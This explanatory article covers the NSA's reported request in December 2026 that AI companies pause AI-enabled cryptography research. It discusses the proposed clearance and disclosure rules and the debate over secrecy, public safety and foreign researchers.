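Three days later, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. Until then, the pause had looked like OpenAI's own decision. The agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated closely with it, according to the summary in Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

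The pause may not have been complete. Reuters' two anonymous sources said all three companies had paused, but VandeHei writes that this is unclear. Anthropic also published a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption on 30 November, when its research was supposedly on hold. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers did not consider the attack practical. Anthropic may have finished that work before October, or the pause may not have covered it.

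### A warning without details

On 2 December, the NSA publicly urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but did not name the systems (Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Eight technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and the three AI developers, issued a joint statement urging organisations to make the same move.

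The missing details caused confusion. On the same day, the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal". He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography (two very common kinds of public key encryption) was affected. He may only have been cautious, but readers could easily take his advice as a hint about what the government had left out. Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, lost more than 20% of its value, according to *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026).

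Anthropic and OpenAI tried to calm the public with their joint statement on 5 December. They said the weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics but did not affect the American post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. Those dates could help a rival work out how capable a model has to be to find the same weaknesses.

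Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention any pause or the NSA's request, which they were reportedly following. But they implicitly disagreed with the agency by defending the research, saying that ciphers "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". They also cited Shafi Goldwasser, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

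### The rules the NSA is considering

On 6 December, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering three rules and had shared them with AI companies. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The NSA would get a first look at significant findings from AI code-breaking. Companies would also have to limit how much commercial users could use AI to find weaknesses in ciphers.

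The last two rules would partly formalise what the companies already do. Anthropic and OpenAI promptly reported their discoveries to the government and said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Requiring clearances would be a much bigger change, because it would let the government decide who could do the research.

The table compares the main features of classification with what was publicly known about AI code-breaking research in early December 2026.

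| Feature of classification | AI code-breaking research |
|---|---|
| Only people with a need to know may see the work | OpenAI reportedly adopted this rule for its staff; Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to their findings |
| Researchers need security clearances | The NSA is considering it |
| The government controls disclosure | The companies consulted it on what to disclose and when |
| An official formally classifies the information | No known decision |
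| People who disclose it can go to prison | No known penalty for disclosing a company's own findings |

It is unclear whether the NSA's proposals would have any legal force. Reuters could not determine whether the agency meant them as formal requirements, how the government would impose them or which agency would enforce them. The Commerce Department has usually controlled exports of cryptography. The NSA could put such terms in a contract, but existing law gives it no general power over research that a company pays for itself. No agency had announced the rules by 7 December, when *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) described the same gaps.

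Reuters also could not establish how widely the rules would apply. "Sensitive cryptography work" could cover only a dozen specialists looking for flaws in one cipher, or any mathematician at an AI company who studies prime numbers. The proposals, as reported, apply to people in the AI industry, so a university team using a downloadable model might not need clearances.

The limits on commercial users would be especially hard to enforce. A bank's engineer who wants to test the bank's encryption might ask a model the same question as a criminal who wants to break it. A company could offer fuller access to customers it had vetted, as Anthropic has done with its Mythos models. But a user who couldn't get an answer from an American model could try a downloadable Chinese one.

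### What makes code-breaking different

The NSA has mathematicians who can read a result about a cipher and judge for themselves how dangerous it is. Officials could not easily do that with a new AI training method.

The agency also has its own stake in the results, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. VandeHei notes that some of the best tools at its headquarters have long been highly classified. If a company's model rediscovered one of them and the finding were published, the NSA could lose a source of intelligence. Admiral Inman had a similar worry about university research in the 1970s.

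Findings are also easier to identify in code-breaking than in most AI research. A result usually concerns a particular cipher, and experts can check whether it is right. Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that a complete attack that runs in a few hours is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. Smaller improvements are harder to check and may need a formal proof, as well as human experts to confirm that the proof addresses the right question. In either case, an official could say fairly precisely what to keep secret and why.

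Code-breaking research is narrower than AI research as a whole, but its boundaries are less clear than they seem. OpenAI's October results alarmed cryptographers even though they mostly demonstrated general mathematical ability. Caputo and colleagues describe rumours in late November that AI was close to solving P versus NP, the question of whether every puzzle with an easily checked answer is also easy to solve. Mathematicians study it for its own sake, but a solution could have major consequences for encryption. A model that improves at mathematics will probably also improve at code-breaking, so a pause on code-breaking research does not stop that ability from growing.

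Code-breaking is also unusual because disclosure can directly cause harm. A rival who learns a cheaper way to train models still needs chips, data and months of work to benefit, while someone who learns a practical way to break a common cipher could start reading private messages much sooner. The cipher's users could not all replace it quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several years to move their systems to the new standards, and even their accelerated plans run into the first half of 2027.

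Publishing a way to break current ciphers would still do some harm after everyone had switched to new ones. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, and new ciphers cannot protect what has already been collected. A method of breaking the old ciphers could therefore be worth keeping secret for many years.

Pausing code-breaking research also costs the companies little revenue, because they make their money selling access to models. Anthropic lost its newest products for more than two weeks under the June export order, but its customers could keep using its models while it paused the research. The companies therefore had less reason to resist the NSA's request than they would have to resist an order classifying their model weights.

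Officials went further with code-breaking research because they had a strong reason to want secrecy and could get some of it by asking. The law does not explain the difference. The executive order on classification covers neither a training method nor a weakness that a company finds with its own money, because both are the company's private information.

### Who should decide?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" on a podcast released on 6 December, and said the government was right to decide how such work is done and "who sees what when". He described encryption as a "special case", so his support for government control did not extend to AI research in general. The podcast belongs to Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen had been alarmed by the idea of officials classifying mathematics.

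There is a good argument for Altman's position. A company whose model finds a weakness in a cipher may not know which military systems use that cipher or whether a foreign government has already found the same flaw. The NSA is more likely to know both. Companies also compete for attention and customers, so they have reasons to publish impressive results even when other people would bear most of the risk.

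Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the NSA's plan would fail because foreign AI companies could freely do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said, according to Geo News. The December discoveries give his argument some support. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a capable enough model can find serious flaws without help from another laboratory, though the companies did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses.

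A long pause could also use up much of the American lead. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. By those estimates, the pause has lasted about two-thirds as long as the lead. Most estimates of the lead are longer, and two months is less than a third of the seven-month average that Epoch AI found. The comparison is also rough, because these figures measure general ability, and Anthropic may be able to catch up quickly if its models keep improving during the pause.

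Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that limiting the search for weaknesses could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed to attack. He wants to preserve open research and responsible disclosure, in which researchers report a flaw to the people who can fix it before making it public.

These objections are much stronger against pausing research than against withholding methods. A cipher's users need to know which systems to change, but not how to break them. A pause, however, could prevent American companies from finding the next weakness at all, while a foreign laboratory keeps looking. Castro's preferred approach also involves some temporary secrecy. The companies followed much of that approach in December, although they have not said when, if ever, they will publish the details.

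Critics also doubt that the NSA would use early access mainly to protect people. If the agency learned of a new weakness first, it could warn the public, or it could keep quiet and read foreign messages. Wheatley reports that Soghoian told Reuters, "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". Castro points out that the NSA secretly influenced an American standard for generating cryptographic keys. The standards agency withdrew the algorithm after leaks in 2013 exposed the NSA's efforts to weaken encryption.

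The NSA's behaviour in December is some evidence that it would also protect the public. It issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected, according to VandeHei, and all three welcomed the warning and the guidance that followed. But the public can judge the agency only by the weaknesses it reveals, and cannot know whether it has kept others for its own use.

### Researchers shut out of their own work

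The clearance rule would be hardest on foreign researchers. One of Reuters' sources said that classification could bar some non-American cryptographers from reading their own work. American AI companies employ foreign experts around the world and would have to seek exemptions for them or reserve important research for American staff.

Suppose a French cryptographer at a laboratory in California used a model to find a cryptographic weakness. Under a strict clearance rule, she could lose access to her notes, the model's output and any later work by her colleagues, but she would still remember the main idea. If she returned to France, American officials would find it hard to stop her from continuing the research there, perhaps for a company that did not consult the NSA.

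Her legal duties would depend on how the government imposed the rule. If the NSA had only asked her employer to comply, she would be bound mainly by her employment contract. If officials had validly classified the work, she could be prosecuted for disclosing it. The Commerce Department eventually exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from its June export order. The NSA could make a similar exception, but it might be reluctant to exempt research that could reveal how to read American secrets.

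The laboratory could instead ask her to work on defence, for example by helping to choose replacements for the weak ciphers. That might not solve the problem, because the best way to test whether a new cipher is safe is to try to break it.
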